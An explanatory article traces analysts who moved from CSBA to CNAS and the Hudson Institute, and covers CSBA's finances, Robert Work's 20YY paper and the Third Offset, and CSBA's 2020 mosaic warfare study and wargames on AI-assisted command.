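# Staff moves from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments to CNAS and the Hudson Institute

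## CSBA, its founder and its funding up to 2016

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a small think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies future warfare and the American defense budget. Four of its analysts later worked at one or both of two larger institutes, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hudson Institute. They came to write about artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons, so their careers can help show whether analysts take their ideas about such weapons with them when they change jobs.

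| Analyst | At CSBA | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Work | Until 2009, latterly as vice president for strategic studies | Under secretary of the Navy, 2009–13; head of CNAS, 2013–14; deputy secretary of defense, 2014–17; then CNAS again |
| Andrew Krepinevich | President until March 2016, senior fellow until March 2017 | Fellowships at both CNAS and Hudson |
| Bryan Clark | Senior fellow through 2019 | Hudson, from 2020 |
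| Timothy Walton | Co-author of a CSBA missile study in 2019 | Hudson, from 2020 |

CSBA is the smallest of the three institutes. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 24 employees, revenue of $5.2 million and expenses of $5.7 million. CSBA names about sixty sponsors for the past five years, including several Pentagon offices and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Other sponsors include the defense ministries of Japan, Taiwan and Britain, arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, and Saronic Technologies, a young company that builds autonomous boats. CSBA gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell which sponsors matter most.

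Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both held senior posts in Democratic administrations, founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS describes itself as bipartisan and has close ties to the Democratic Party. It took in $8.8 million in the year to September 2015, while CSBA took in $5.5 million in calendar 2015. CNAS's donors have included Northrop Grumman, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, the US government and Taiwan's representative office in Washington.

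Hudson is by far the oldest of the three think tanks. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had become well known at the RAND Corporation, founded it with colleagues in 1961. It leans conservative and relies on donations from foundations, individuals and companies, including defense contractors.

### From the Defense Budget Project to CSBA

CSBA began as the Defense Budget Project, which Gordon Adams set up in 1983 within another Washington institute, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In its published history, CSBA describes the early work as independent analysis of the Reagan military buildup. When the Cold War ended and budgets shrank, the project began studying how to match military commitments to less money.

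Krepinevich came from the Army, where he had served for 21 years and spent part of his last years in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In 1995 he turned the Defense Budget Project into CSBA, keeping the budget work and adding defense strategy and the study of future war.

The dates given for the start of Krepinevich's presidency and for CSBA's formation differ by two years. Defense One's *Shake-Up Underway at Prominent Washington Think Tank*, a press report of July 2015, dates his presidency from 1993, and in a statement that CSBA (2015) released that month, Krepinevich wrote of 22 years as its president. But CSBA's history and tax return both give 1995 as its year of formation. The dates are consistent if he took charge of the Defense Budget Project in 1993 and refounded it as a new legal entity, under a new name, in 1995. The announcement of his successor, which appeared in Small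 Wars Journal's *CSBA Welcomes New President* (2015), treats the two events as one by calling him founder and president since the institute's "inception 22 years ago". Elsewhere CSBA dates its founding to 1983.

### The Office of Net Assessment and its vocabulary

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) dates from 1973 and served as a think tank inside the Pentagon. In an article that CNAS (2025) posted, Krepinevich traces it to an agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, then the secretaries of state and defense. Its task was to tell the secretary of defense how the United States compared with the Soviet Union, including the current balance, the trends, each side's advantages, and future problems and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, whom Pentagon insiders called "Yoda", directed ONA from the start until January 2015. He looked 20 to 30 years ahead and bought much of his research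 from outside, so ONA was both a source of ideas and a customer for CSBA.

The revolution in military affairs was the idea that most closely linked CSBA and the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). In the early 1990s, ONA's analysts were exploring what they called a military-technical revolution, meaning the combined effect of precision guidance, stealth and sensors on military effectiveness. Krepinevich wrote one of the early studies in 1992, while he worked at ONA, and CSBA published it in 2002. Both organizations came to think that "military-technical revolution" overemphasized hardware. They preferred "revolution in military affairs" for a large change in how militaries fight, which requires new operating methods and organizations as well as new technology.

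In the early 2000s CSBA asked what an opponent could do with the same technology. Its answer was anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of long-range sensors and missiles to keep an enemy's forces out of a region or restrict them once inside. China was the main case. It could concentrate its forces close to home, while American forces in the Western Pacific depended on a few land bases and long supply lines by sea and air. Krepinevich, Barry Watts and Robert Work set out the problem in a 2003 CSBA study, and CSBA then ran several series of wargames on it, with hundreds of participants from inside and outside the armed services.

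Three more terms recur in this literature, and one example illustrates them. A radar aircraft detects a hostile ship, a data link carries the ship's position to a headquarters, an officer there decides to attack, and a submarine fires a missile. The linked sensors, commanders and weapons make up a *battle network*. The sequence from detection through decision to attack is a *kill chain*. *Command and control* (C2) is the process by which the officer directs the submarine and hears back from it. Much of the later argument about military AI concerns how far software should take over the decision to attack.

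CSBA was interested in breaking an opponent's network well before AI became the main topic. In 2010 it published AirSea Battle, a plan for the Navy and Air Force to fight together against China's A2/AD forces. American forces would first have to survive the opening attack, then mount what CSBA calls a "blinding campaign" against the enemy's battle networks, suppress its long-range surveillance and missiles, and take the initiative. The second stage, for a long war, covered a distant blockade, supply, and faster industrial production.

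CSBA says in its own history, where it has every reason to claim foresight, that its A2/AD work started a debate well before the wider defense community saw the danger. The dates give this some support, since the study came out in 2003 and, by CSBA's account, general attention followed only in the late 2000s and early 2010s. They do not show that the Pentagon changed its mind because of CSBA, since officials could also see that China was building the missiles during those years.

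### The money

The Washington Post reported in 2012 that about 40 percent of CSBA's annual revenue had come from ONA. Defense One repeated the figure in July 2015 and reported that contributions and grants had fallen from $4.6 million in 2011 to $2.6 million in 2013, which it attributed to less work from ONA. Corporate consulting had grown over the same period from $257,294 to nearly $2.2 million. Much of the consulting was for one major defense firm, according to people who knew the contracts and would not speak publicly.

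ProPublica's *Center For Strategic And Budgetary Assessments* provides yearly tax data that can be used to check this and extend it to later years. The last row below comes from CSBA's return for 2024. "Program services" means work that clients pay for, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions and grants | Program services | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year's end |
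|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5.10 | 4.55 | 0.50 | −0.52 | 9.65 |
| 2012 | 5.91 | 4.59 | 0.96 | +0.54 | 10.16 |
| 2013 | 5.46 | 2.59 | 2.51 | +0.19 | 10.80 |
| 2014 | 6.28 | 2.94 | 2.85 | +0.06 | 10.89 |
| 2015 | 5.55 | 2.38 | 2.65 | −0.88 | 9.45 |
| 2016 | 6.67 | 3.82 | 2.24 | −1.16 | 8.34 |
| 2020 | 4.31 | 1.12 | 3.16 | −1.16 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 5.25 | 5.24 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.53 |

Contributions to CSBA held steady through 2012, then fell by $2.0 million in 2013. That drop is about 40 percent of CSBA's 2011 revenue, which would fit with ONA having withdrawn most of its grant money at once. The match could be a coincidence, since the returns do not list the donors and the 40 percent is a newspaper's round figure for an unstated period.

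Total revenue barely fell, because income from paid work replaced the lost grants. For readers of CSBA's studies, this shift to paid work is the more important change. Up to 2012, the institute's income came mostly from grants, many of them from an office that wanted to know what war might look like in 20 or 30 years. From 2013, nearly half its income came from clients, including at least one big weapons maker. Neither Defense One nor the tax data offers evidence that this altered what CSBA wrote.

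The split between contributions and program services is a poor guide to who paid CSBA, because it records how CSBA classified each payment. Program services came to $500,198 in 2011, nearly twice what Defense One counted as corporate consulting, so the category includes other work as well. By 2023 CSBA was booking almost all its income as contributions and almost none as program services, though Pentagon offices and arms makers still filled its list of sponsors. In the 2024 return, the line for government grants is blank.

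CSBA had about 15 employees in 2015. In 2013 Krepinevich received $828,553 in salary and other compensation, about 15 percent of CSBA's revenue that year, and his vice president, Jim Thomas, received $644,351.

CSBA ran a deficit every year from 2015 to 2020, and its net assets fell from $10.9 million to $0.9 million. Clark and Walton left for Hudson at the end of this period. Money may have been a reason for their move, but the only evidence for that here is the timing.

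### The departures of 2015 and 2016

On 20 July 2015 CSBA announced that Krepinevich would step down early the next year and that Todd Harrison, its leading budget analyst, would leave in the fall. Harrison, who had been at CSBA for six years, was going to direct defense budget analysis at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a larger Washington think tank.

Krepinevich said he was leaving "to devote more time to the work I enjoy the most", by which he meant thinking and writing about defense policy and taking part in public debate. Defense One's reporter, however, called the departures a major shake-up that came after a steep decline in Pentagon grants, and noted that the news about Krepinevich followed a board meeting the week before. Marshall, whose office had paid for much of CSBA's work, had retired that January.

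These accounts can both be true. Defense One quoted nobody who said that the board had pushed Krepinevich out or that he was leaving because of the money, and the worst of the fall in grants had come two years earlier. His later work fits his own explanation fairly well. CSBA's tax filings list him as president until March 2016 and then as a distinguished senior fellow until March 2017, and in that last year CSBA published his study of American defense strategy for Europe and Asia. But a president who has to replace $2 million a year in grants with consulting contracts has less time to write, so the financial trouble may have helped make the job less attractive to him.

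Nelson Ford, a former Army under secretary who chaired the board, promised a wide search for a successor. By early December the board had chosen Thomas Mahnken, who took over in March 2016 and was still president in 2024. Mahnken had taught strategy for nearly 20 years at the Naval War College and Johns Hopkins University, and had worked on policy planning in the Pentagon from 2006 to 2009. Under him CSBA stayed close to its old subjects, though according to its history, the question by then had shifted from whether there would be competition with China and Russia to how to compete. In 2020 it published a study of mosaic warfare, a DARPA concept for fighting with many small units that commanders recombine with the help of software.

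### ONA and CSBA since 2025

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close ONA. Breaking Defense, which obtained his memo, reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) that he had its civilian staff reassigned, sent its officers back to their services and told contracting officials to end all its contracts. He also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild the office around his priorities. A month earlier Senator Chuck Grassley had written to ask him whether the office was still necessary, and had accused it of wasting money.

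A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported that he did not explain how its new mission would differ from the old one. In the article that CNAS and the Hudson Institute both carried, Krepinevich objected to the decision and called for it to be "urgently revisited". He had worked in the office and had also run an institute that depended on its money.

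The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored ONA in a downgraded form, and its budget is now smaller. However, the Department of Defense (2026) puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in an August 2026 list of key officials. The list covers posts, not offices, so probably the office survives but its director no longer ranks among the Pentagon's senior officials.

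Breaking Defense expected the canceled contracts to hurt several Washington think tanks. CSBA, which names ONA among its recent sponsors, has continued to operate. On 4 November 2026 it published its annual study of the defense budget, the 41st in a series that began with the Defense Budget Project. In *Plan B for Defense Hawks*, Sharp (2026) expects Congress to approve less than the $1.5 trillion that the Trump administration requested for 2027, and recommends settling for either $1.11 trillion or $1.05 trillion.

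## Robert Work's path from CSBA to the Navy, CNAS and the Pentagon

Robert Work served in the Marine Corps for 27 years and retired as a colonel in September 2001. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Robert O. Work*, an official biography, he joined CSBA in 2002 as senior fellow for maritime affairs. The department's fuller *Robert O. Work* (2015) gives 2007 as the year he became vice president. He served as under secretary of the Navy for four years between leaving CSBA and joining CNAS.

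### CSBA and the Navy, 2002–2013

Work wrote or co-wrote eight monographs at CSBA, according to CNAS's *Robert O. Work*. He kept returning to the A2/AD problem he had studied with Krepinevich and Watts in 2003. He and Watts spent 2006 discussing how guided weapons had changed war, and Watts turned the discussion into a CSBA study in 2007.

In a 2008 CSBA study, Work and Thomas Ehrhard made the case for a stealthy unmanned combat aircraft that could fly from Navy carriers, refuel in the air and stay up longer than any pilot could endure. The carriers could then operate farther from an enemy's missiles. The study's title lists the aircraft's merits as range, persistence, stealth and networking, but doesn't mention machine intelligence.

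Work became under secretary of the Navy, the department's second-ranking civilian, in May 2009. Robert Martinage, another CSBA analyst, also joined the Obama administration in 2009 and was Work's deputy from 2010. By November 2013, some months after Work had left, the Navy was testing an experimental unmanned jet, the X-47B, aboard the carrier Theodore Roosevelt. Work and Ehrhard had wanted this kind of aircraft, but the Navy had ordered the X-47B in 2007, before their study came out.

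### CNAS and *20YY*, 2013–2014

Work ran CNAS for about a year. CNAS (2014) credits him with setting up seven research programs and enlarging the research staff. His main publication there, written with Shawn Brimley, CNAS's director of studies, appeared in January 2014, three months before the Senate confirmed him for the Pentagon. *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* (Work and Brimley, 2014) predicted that unmanned and autonomous systems would come to dominate warfare.

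They begin by arguing that most unguided shells and bombs miss, and miss by more as the range grows, so armies had to mass hundreds of weapons to hit anything far away. A guided weapon corrects its own course and is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. To use that range, a military needs a battle network that can find distant targets. The United States built such networks first, and guided weapons rose from under 10 percent of the munitions it used in the 1991 Gulf War to nearly 65 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

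Work and Brimley then argued that this lead was ending. China could already reach American bases across East Asia with ballistic missiles, and Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah. Attack was also cheaper than defense. A defender will lose a long exchange if it fires two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million, to be sure of stopping one ballistic missile.

The United States could not simply buy a larger force either. According to figures from CSBA's Todd Harrison, pay and benefits per active-duty service member had risen 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and even if growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel could take 46 percent of the defense budget by 2021. New crewed ships and aircraft also cost much more than the ones they replaced, so the force would probably shrink just as battle became deadlier.

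Work and Brimley proposed unmanned systems as the solution. Civilian companies were already paying to develop much of the technology, including AI, robotics and small power supplies. A military could build cheap machines in large numbers and expect to lose many of them. A swarm can survive the loss of individual machines and weakens gradually, whereas one hit on an expensive aircraft removes all of its capability. Numbers would therefore matter again, after decades in which the United States had relied on quality.

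The swarm would jam and deceive the enemy's defenses and pass target locations to human controllers, who would keep control of the mission and could authorize lethal attacks. But Work and Brimley expected fewer cases in which "humans must remain in the loop" as AI improved. They noted that Israel's Harpy drone already found and attacked radars without human supervision, and that the United States had nothing as autonomous.

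Their model for cooperation was chess, where teams of people and computers had beaten both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which weakens the example and leaves open how long people will contribute to a military team.

Work and Brimley thought the change carried risks. Over decades, crews of ships and aircraft had developed habits that kept encounters from escalating, but no such habits existed for drones. When a Chinese military drone flew toward the disputed Senkaku islands in September 2013, Japan scrambled fighters. Because the technology was commercial, an opponent could also surprise the United States, and small rich states could field forces out of proportion to their populations.

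The paper's conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. Early on, it presents as a hypothesis that these trends may produce a revolution in warfare. Some twenty pages later, it states that only the date is in doubt, though the pages between mostly list promising technologies.

*20YY* draws heavily on CSBA's work. Its notes cite nine CSBA publications, and Work and Brimley call Watts's 2007 study one of two "foundational readings". The title adapts "20XX", the unspecified year in which ONA set a series of war games, held between 1995 and 2000, so that players would not argue about dates. Martinage and Michael Vickers wrote up those games for CSBA. Christopher Dougherty, who also went from CSBA to the Pentagon and then to CNAS, co-wrote another of the nine publications, on directed-energy weapons.

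Work and Brimley did, however, avoid CSBA's preferred term, "revolution in military affairs", and went back to the older "military-technical revolution". They associated the newer term with two ideas they rejected: that technology would lift the fog of war and that future wars would be short and nearly bloodless. Work brought the account of guided weapons with him from CSBA, but he added most of the material on AI and robotics later, mainly from outside sources: books by the political scientist P. W. Singer and the economist Tyler Cowen, consultants' reports and popular magazines. He and Brimley also thanked Paul Scharre, a new CNAS colleague who was to lead its research on robotic warfare.

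### The Third Offset Strategy, 2014–2017

Work took office as deputy secretary of defense on 5 May 2014 and served under three secretaries until July 2017. In August 2014 he called for a "third offset strategy", and on 3 September Secretary Chuck Hagel announced that he had assigned Work to devise one. An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's strengths, instead of matching the size of its forces.

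Work (2015) explained the reasoning at CNAS that December in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. In the 1950s the United States had offset larger Soviet armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. The threat to use them stopped being credible once the Soviet Union caught up in strategic nuclear arms, and from 1973 the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons that almost never missed. By 2015 this advantage was shrinking too, because two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons while the United States had been preoccupied with the Middle East for 14 years.

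American forces would therefore have to break into a distant region under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, then fight there against equally modern weapons, facing cyber and electronic attacks throughout. Work pointed to eastern Ukraine, where commanders had reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio.

The Pentagon had spent 18 months reviewing the problem, and Work said that cooperation between people and machines kept coming up. He acknowledged that members of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, believed AI had reached an inflection point but could not prove it scientifically. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) reports that in May 2016 he said the strategy "basically hypothesizes" that AI and autonomy will bring a new era of such cooperation.

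Work divided the effort into five areas. The list below follows *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a Military.com report of September 2016, with details on weapons from a chapter that he wrote later:

- Learning machines: software that learns from data instead of following fixed rules.
- Human-machine collaboration: computers that help people make better and faster decisions.
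- Assisted human operations: a connection to the battle network for every pilot, soldier, sailor and Marine.
- Human-machine combat teaming: crewed and unmanned systems that fight together.
- Network-enabled autonomous weapons: weapons that coordinate their attacks, or report on enemy defenses so that the next salvo can change its plan.

The categories were loosely defined. Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) described assisted human operations as automation that reduces the need for manpower, while Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation* described them as exoskeletons and wearable devices. Nextgov also listed "semi-autonomous" weapons, but the 2016 reports listed autonomous ones. That difference matters a great deal for policy, but it may come from the reporters' paraphrases rather than from Work.

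Brookings quotes Work as calling AI and autonomy in the battle network "the most important thing we can do first", which put software for finding targets and planning ahead of robots that fight. Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI project, followed that order. Work signed the memo creating it in April 2017. Maven's software picks out objects such as vehicles in drone video, which the military was collecting faster than its analysts could watch.

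Maven speeds up the first step of the kill chain, but it doesn't fire weapons, and an analyst decides what to do with its results. Thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in the project, and Google declined to renew its contract in 2018.

In the later chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work expected such systems to make mistakes in combat, as people do. He thought it would be enough if they decided faster than people and no worse, because the side with the quicker battle network would then win more often. But a fast error can do more damage than a slow one, and a system that is right as often as a person may still fail in ways a person would not. Work also doubted that any lead would last, since AI is a commercial technology that China could buy or build too.

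The name "Third Offset" fell out of use soon after Work left office. Defense Secretary James Mattis had stopped using it by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*. But RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* credits the effort with shaping the National Defense Strategy of 2018.

### Martinage's report and the question of influence

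CSBA published its own proposal for a third offset on 27 October 2014, less than two months after Hagel's speech. Martinage (2014), in *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, started from the same problem as Work but focused mainly on hardware. He wanted a "global surveillance and strike" network of stealthy bombers, long-range unmanned aircraft, submarines and underwater drones that could hit targets without bases close to the enemy. The network could not begin to operate before the mid-2020s.

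Distance was central to Martinage's case. Chinese fighters could force American tanker aircraft to stay 750 to 1,000 nautical miles back, farther than any American fighter could fly out and return without refueling. He therefore proposed paying for the network by cutting fighters, surface ships and land forces.

AI has a smaller role in Martinage's plan than in Work's. Martinage called the United States a world leader in the field and valued AI chiefly because it would make unmanned vehicles less dependent on radio links that an enemy could jam. Work wanted it throughout the battle network, including in headquarters. They also differed on deterrence. Work's 2015 speech was about convincing an enemy that an attack would fail, whereas Martinage also wanted to threaten punishment, such as sinking Chinese warships wherever they were.

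The evidence mainly suggests that Work influenced Martinage, rather than the reverse. In his foreword, Martinage quotes Work's August speech and presents the report as one vision of the strategy Work had called for. Tirpak (2014) wrote in the Air Force Magazine column *Aperture* that Pentagon officials "suggest Work strongly influenced the analysis". Tirpak did not name the officials, and Martinage took sole responsibility for his findings, though he had recently served under Work at the Navy.

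There is less evidence that the report changed Work's strategy. The reviews that Work listed in 2015 as the strategy's basis were all the government's own. But Martinage had helped write up the war games that gave *20YY* its name, and both men had worked at CSBA while Watts and Krepinevich were developing their ideas about guided weapons. That shared background probably explains much of the similarity between the two plans.

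In a later report, CNAS called *20YY* the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset. CNAS has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Work brought the paper's central idea into office within months of publishing it. The institutes stayed in contact while he was in office. Brimley's *While We Can*, which CNAS published in December 2015, acknowledges a "great intellectual debt" to Work, who had no part in it, and thanks Martinage for reviewing it.

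### Back at CNAS, from 2017

Work returned to CNAS in September 2017 as a distinguished senior fellow, to do research and mentor younger staff (CNAS, 2017). His CNAS profile lists a seat on the board of Raytheon, which makes guided missiles, and an advisory post at Govini, a data analytics firm that works for the government. Both companies stood to gain if the Pentagon followed his arguments, though that does not make the arguments wrong.

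According to NDIA's *Robert Work*, he was also vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted only people to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The next month CNAS published Work's own *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. As the title suggests, he assumed that militaries would use such weapons and asked how they should.

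In a press interview that the consulting firm WestExec reposted, Work said that the United States needed to convince the public that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons, only technology to counter Russian and Chinese work. That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 list, which included autonomous weapons.

His most detailed later proposal is a CNAS commentary he signed alone, *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (December 2020). It describes a future war, around 2040, as a collision between two battle networks. Each side puts breaking the other's network ahead of destroying its forces. American forces would probably have to absorb the first blow, because no one can count on a president to strike first at a nuclear power.

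Work distinguished "autonomy at rest", meaning software that helps people plan and decide, from "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and weapons that act in the physical world. Both would make the network faster and help it survive. If an attack cut off a unit from headquarters, its people and machines could keep pursuing the commander's goal with authority the commander gave them in advance. But the machines would then have the most freedom when commanders could not supervise them, and Work did not say how a commander would recall a machine that had misread the situation.

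In the commentary, Work recommended building on DARPA's mosaic warfare, which CSBA also studied that year. His notes cite an interview with a DARPA official but nothing by CSBA, whereas *20YY* had cited nine CSBA publications. The commentary was a condensed draft, so its short notes are weak evidence, but they are consistent with his having left CSBA eleven years earlier and had other sources since.

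CNAS now lists Work as senior counselor for defense and distinguished senior fellow. The newest item on his page there is *"We're Not Keeping Up": Why the Future of War Still Eludes U.S. Leaders*. Policy and budget requests have nonetheless moved a long way in the direction he recommended. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, and ordered annual reviews after that. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Work had argued for such a shift since 2014, but the mass use of drones in Ukraine has probably persuaded more people than any think-tank paper.

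## The mosaic warfare study that CSBA published in 2020

Mosaic warfare came from DARPA, not CSBA. Thomas Burns, who directed the agency's Strategic Technology Office until May 2018, coined the term with his deputy, Dan Patt, according to JAPCC's *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a reprint of a DARPA article. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which each fit in only one place, whereas a mosaic tile can go almost anywhere. He and Patt wanted cheap sensors, vehicles and weapons that a commander could combine as freely as tiles, in more ways than an enemy could prepare for.

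Patt left DARPA, became chief executive of Vecna Robotics and joined CSBA as a non-resident senior fellow. On 11 February 2020 CSBA published *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm 2020), which DARPA funded. Harrison Schramm was a former helicopter pilot who specialized in operations research. John Paschkewitz, a program manager in Patt's old office, managed the work for DARPA. DARPA had therefore invented the concept it was paying CSBA to study, and Patt, who had helped to name it, now ran a robotics and AI company.

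CSBA's own contribution was the historical argument. In 2015 Clark and John Stillion wrote a CSBA study of wartime contests such as those between bombers and air defenses. They found that each new radar, jammer or tactic gave an advantage for a shorter time than the one before, which favored the side that adapted faster. The 2020 study reused these cases. According to the study, Allied jamming and deception often kept German fighters and submarines from reaching their targets in time, while German losses in these battles were too light to stop operations.

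DARPA also supported a mosaic report at the Mitchell Institute, the Air Force Association's think tank. *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness* (Deptula, Penney and colleagues, 2019) came out in September 2019, five months before CSBA's study. Mark Gunzinger, one of its four authors, had come from CSBA, which announced his arrival there in January 2010 (CSBA, 2010). He was still the lead author of a CSBA report published on 29 March 2019, *An Air Force for an Era of Great Power Competition* (Gunzinger, Rehberg and colleagues, 2019), which Timothy Walton co-wrote. By September he was a director at Mitchell, so he probably moved that spring or summer. CSBA published another study under his name in January 2020, presumably written before he left.

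Gunzinger could have brought the idea to Mitchell when he moved there, but a simpler explanation is that DARPA was paying both institutes to work on the same concept. The two reports also differ on existing forces. Deptula and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to stay committed to its current weapons programs and thought the Air Force was best placed to lead. Clark and colleagues proposed retiring a small fraction of the large ships, aircraft and ground formations to pay for many smaller units.

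### Decision-centric warfare

Clark and colleagues treated mosaic warfare as one way to carry out a broader approach, decision-centric warfare. They thought American forces still planned to win by attrition, destroying so much of the enemy's force that it cannot continue. A decision-centric force would instead try to make better and faster decisions than the enemy, and to threaten so many different attacks at once that enemy commanders would decide slowly or badly. They expected the threat of such confusion to deter a rival better than firepower, which a rival can counter more obviously by buying more weapons.

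This approach needs many units, and the United States has relatively few. A destroyer or a crewed fighter carries its own sensors, weapons and command equipment, which makes it expensive and worth protecting. It also tends to operate in ways an enemy can learn. Clark and colleagues suggested replacing a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several unmanned vessels, or a pair of fighters with one fighter that directs drones and missiles.

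Simpler units would also be easier to update. The F-22 fighter took about 30 years to develop, and in that time the Soviet and then Russian military fielded six generations of air defenses.

### How a commander would use the software

A human staff would struggle to plan for so many units, so Clark and colleagues gave much of the planning to software. In the version they tested, it worked as follows:

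1. The commander enters a set of tasks, each with a place, a time, a priority and an acceptable level of risk, and estimates the enemy's strength.
2. The software identifies the units within reach of communications, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. Starting with the most important task, the software collects "bids" from the units. A unit's bid is stronger if it is close, fast, in good condition and suitably equipped.
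4. The software combines the winning bids into three courses of action, each of which covers all the tasks.
5. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.

*Mosaic Warfare* compared this bidding to a ride-hailing app, which looks for a suitable car near the passenger. If the task were to jam a coastal radar, a jamming drone 20 miles away would normally outbid one 200 miles away, but not if the closer drone was almost out of fuel.

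People would still decide what to do, and AI would help work out how to do it. A detailed simulation can take minutes when a commander has only seconds, so machine-learning models would instead predict each plan's likely outcome. Some of these models would have little data to learn from. Few forces have jammed modern Chinese or Russian radars in combat, for example, so a model for jamming them would have to learn from small samples, some of them simulated.

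Because such a model's predictions are hard to trace back to its inputs, the authors wanted an explanation with every plan. They expected commanders to check the software closely at first and to trust it more as it built up a "history of effective performance". Later it could send out the orders itself. But in peacetime that history would come mainly from exercises and simulations, which are a weak guide to a war against an enemy trying to mislead the software.

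Perhaps the most unusual part of the design is that the available communications determine who commands which units. Planners normally assign command first, and engineers then try to build a network that connects commanders to their units. Network-centric warfare, an influential American theory from the 1990s, assumed that a commander at headquarters could see a whole region and reach every unit in it. Chinese or Russian jamming would probably make that impossible.

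Clark and colleagues therefore reversed the order. Commanders would control whichever units they could communicate with, and the software would keep each group to a manageable size and assign closely related tasks to one person. If jamming split a force, each part would continue under its own commander. The parts would exchange data whenever a link returned, and while links were down, the software would predict what the other parts were doing.

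The American military already expects junior officers to act on their own when they lose contact with their commanders, a practice it calls mission command. But junior officers have no planning staff, and *Mosaic Warfare* warns that they might fall back on textbook tactics that an enemy could predict. The software would do the planning that a staff normally does.

### The complexity score

To measure how confusing a force might be, Clark and colleagues counted the kill chains it could form. Each chain needs a sensor, a command post (or "node") and a weapon. The complexity score is the natural logarithm of the number of possible chains:

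complexity = ln(sensors × command nodes × weapons)

For example, a hypothetical group with 3 sensors, 2 command nodes and 4 weapons can form 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 chains, which gives a score of ln 24, or about 3.2. A larger group with 10 sensors, 5 command nodes and 12 weapons can form 600 chains, which gives a score of about 6.4. The larger group has three times as many parts but 25 times as many chains, and its score is twice as high.

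The calculation assumes that every sensor can pass data to every node, and every node to every weapon. It counts a useless chain the same as a deadly one and ignores what the enemy notices. Splitting one large ship into several smaller units also raises the number of combinations almost automatically. A mosaic force's higher score therefore comes mostly from its design, and it is harder to find out whether the score matters in battle.

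### The wargames

CSBA ran three wargames set around 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. The second involved a regional power attacking American allies, and included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. In the third and hardest, American forces had to disable radars and missiles that a strong enemy had placed in Kenya and Tanzania.

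A traditional team played each game with a projection of current forces and planning methods. A mosaic team had smaller units and a simplified version of the control software. The two forces had roughly equal capability overall. The organizers wanted to test five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can learn to trust the software | Players quickly accepted most of its plans | Players could not write their own plans |
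| Greater complexity will harm enemy decisions | Mosaic forces had much higher complexity scores | The games did not measure the effect on the enemy |
| Commanders can mount more actions at once | Mosaic teams did so in the second and third games | The mosaic side had more players |
| Decisions will be faster | Mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently | Only the mosaic side had planning software |
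| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | Only the mosaic side reached its objective in the third game | The enemy followed a script |

In the third game, both teams began by attacking many places at once. The mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or unmanned, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's. The mosaic team then concentrated on the main missile sites and reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team lost expensive units that it could not spare, switched to one operation at a time, and was still trying to disable missile launchers in the last phase.

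The study's most serious limit is that its games used a scripted enemy. The organizers sometimes adjusted the script in response to the players, but no opposing team had to work out what the Americans were doing. The games therefore could not test whether mosaic warfare would confuse enemy commanders, which the theory depends on. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that complexity harmed enemy decisions, and recommended further games with a live opponent.

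The mosaic side had three planning groups and a command group, so it may have planned more actions because it had more people. *Mosaic Warfare* notes that the traditional team may also have benefited from being smaller, since fewer people had to agree. In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap by leaving more of the detail to subordinates, which required no new technology. As its losses grew, though, it had to plan its tactics more carefully, and the fifth turn took so long that the team had no time to plan a sixth.

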